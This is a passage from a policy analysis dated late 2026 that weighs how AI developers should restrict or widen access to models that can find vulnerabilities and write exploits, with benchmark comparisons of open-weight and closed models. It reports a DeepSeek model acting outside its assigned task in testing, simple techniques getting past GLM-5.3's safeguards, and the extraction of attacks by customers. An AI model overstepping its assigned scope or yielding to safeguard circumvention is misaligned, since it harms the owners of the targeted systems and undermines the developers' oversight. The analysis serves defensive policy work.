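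GLM-5.3 is much weaker at complete attacks. In October, Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 scenarios that required coordinating several dependent steps. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Irregular also examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 searched open-source code for flaws. In about 80% of them, code it had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, so it may be worse at finding new flaws than its score suggests.

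Two tests from November suggest that for more routine work the lag has almost gone:

- The testing company Vals had models follow multi-step instructions in simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, while OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.
- The security firm A Security planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of the five closed models in the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models were all commercial ones, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test says little about the strongest restricted models.

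L therefore varies by task. It is close to zero for finding common web flaws and was about five months for matching Mythos Preview at writing exploits. It is still unknown for breaking into a hardened network. In early September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which later solved AISI's hardest range. If the lag of four to seven months also holds for that ability, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027.

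### How Anthropic's forecast stands

Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months. That period runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast as a whole.

The part of the forecast that worried Anthropic most, a release without strong safeguards, came true early. By the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had written for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that "those models have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. However, one open-weight release does not show that many companies have such models, as the forecast predicted. OpenAI had a comparable model before the forecast, and it restricts access to its cyber capabilities.

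If defenders had fixed 10% of their known flaws each month from April, they would have fixed about 40% by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. At 3% a month, they would have fixed about 14%.

### What each policy depends on

The case for wide direct access is strongest where attackers can already download an equally good model, because refusing defenders then protects nobody. The harm from a diversion depends on how much more an attacker could do with the restricted model than with the best open-weight one. If the difference is almost nothing, even frequent diversions do little harm. Defenders can also use open-weight models themselves. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face used them to fight off the attack by OpenAI's models in July. In the Vals tests, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. The head of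 Vals thinks that such prices will draw defenders to open models and that access limits may work less well than developers expect.

Where the restricted model is well ahead, the developer has to compare the benefit of direct access with the harm. If q is 0.5%, the developer should expect one diversion a year for every 200 organisations. Direct access is worthwhile if the repairs those 200 organisations make in a year prevent more harm than one diversion causes.

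People disagree widely about how harmful a diversion would be. Lambert argued in the autumn that if Mythos had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk, partly because little seemed to have happened in the month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. At the end of that month, he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He has a point that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The disclosures are hard to interpret because defenders who use AI to search for vulnerabilities also produce more of them.

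The case for mediated access is strongest for organisations too small to qualify for direct access. It depends on the rate of extraction, how much harm the extracted material can do, and whether the restricted model finds more for these customers than an open-weight model would in the same product. For ordinary web flaws, A Security's results suggest that a partner may not need the restricted model, and leaving it out would remove the risk of misuse. The partner would still have to monitor the open model's behaviour, especially in tests of live systems, because DeepSeek reported findings outside its assigned task on at least 4.5% of the leads it followed, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models.

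The argument for holding a model back is that the developer can always release it later but can't recall an exploit. The benefit of waiting depends on the share of flaws that defenders fix before a comparable model arrives, and therefore on both k and L. Because delay alone doesn't fix any flaws, giving the model to a small group of defenders, as Anthropic did in April, is usually better than giving it to nobody.

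Restricting access may also lengthen the time rivals need to catch up. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did badly at exploits because rivals train on US models' answers, and classifiers block the answers about advanced attacks. This is plausible, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploit writing only a few weeks later, so any such effect did not delay Z.ai for long.

A short delay helps defenders very little. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. At a rate of 10% a month, defenders with access could have fixed about 5% of their known flaws in that time. Z.ai also had to get the safeguards right before release, because it could not withdraw the weights afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic host their own models and can change the safeguards at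 any time, so they have less reason to withhold a model completely.

### When to loosen or tighten access

A developer could base its decisions on four measurements.

| Measurement | Loosen access if | Tighten access if |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over open-weight models | An open-weight model does as well at exploit writing and complete attacks | A new model completes attacks that no open-weight model can |
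| Extraction by customers | Skilled testers with customer accounts fail to get a usable attack | A tester or a customer succeeds |
| Repairs | Users install fixes faster than new findings arrive | The stock of unfixed flaws grows and partners can't protect it |
| Detection | The developer catches staged misuse within days | Real misuse goes unnoticed for weeks |

The developer should apply these conditions to particular abilities, not to a whole model. It could stop blocking searches for common web flaws, which open-weight models already do well, while still restricting exploits for browsers and operating systems. If testers extract an attack from one product, the developer should suspend that product without restricting the other partners.

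A growing stock of unfixed flaws is a weaker reason to tighten access than it seems, because taking the model away from defenders doesn't stop attackers from finding the same flaws with an open-weight one. In most cases, slowing new scans and moving the money and staff to repairs would be better. O'Shei similarly argues that screening users only delays misuse and that the software still has to withstand equivalent models once they are widely available.

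The developer should widen access in steps and, after each step, wait longer than it usually takes to discover misuse. One of Anthropic's own incidents went unnoticed for about three months, so a clean record over four weeks would be weak evidence that no one had misused the model. The developer should tighten access much faster, because each day of delay can give an attacker another exploit.

At the start of December 2026, there is a good case for loosening access restrictions for defensive work that needs no more than Mythos Preview's abilities, because GLM-5.3 is freely available and nearly as good at writing exploits. Anthropic moved in this direction in October by opening its Mythos models to individual applicants. The same case does not yet exist for GPT-6 Cyber or for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off, because no open-weight model is known to have solved AISI's hardest range or matched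 OpenAI's Linux results.
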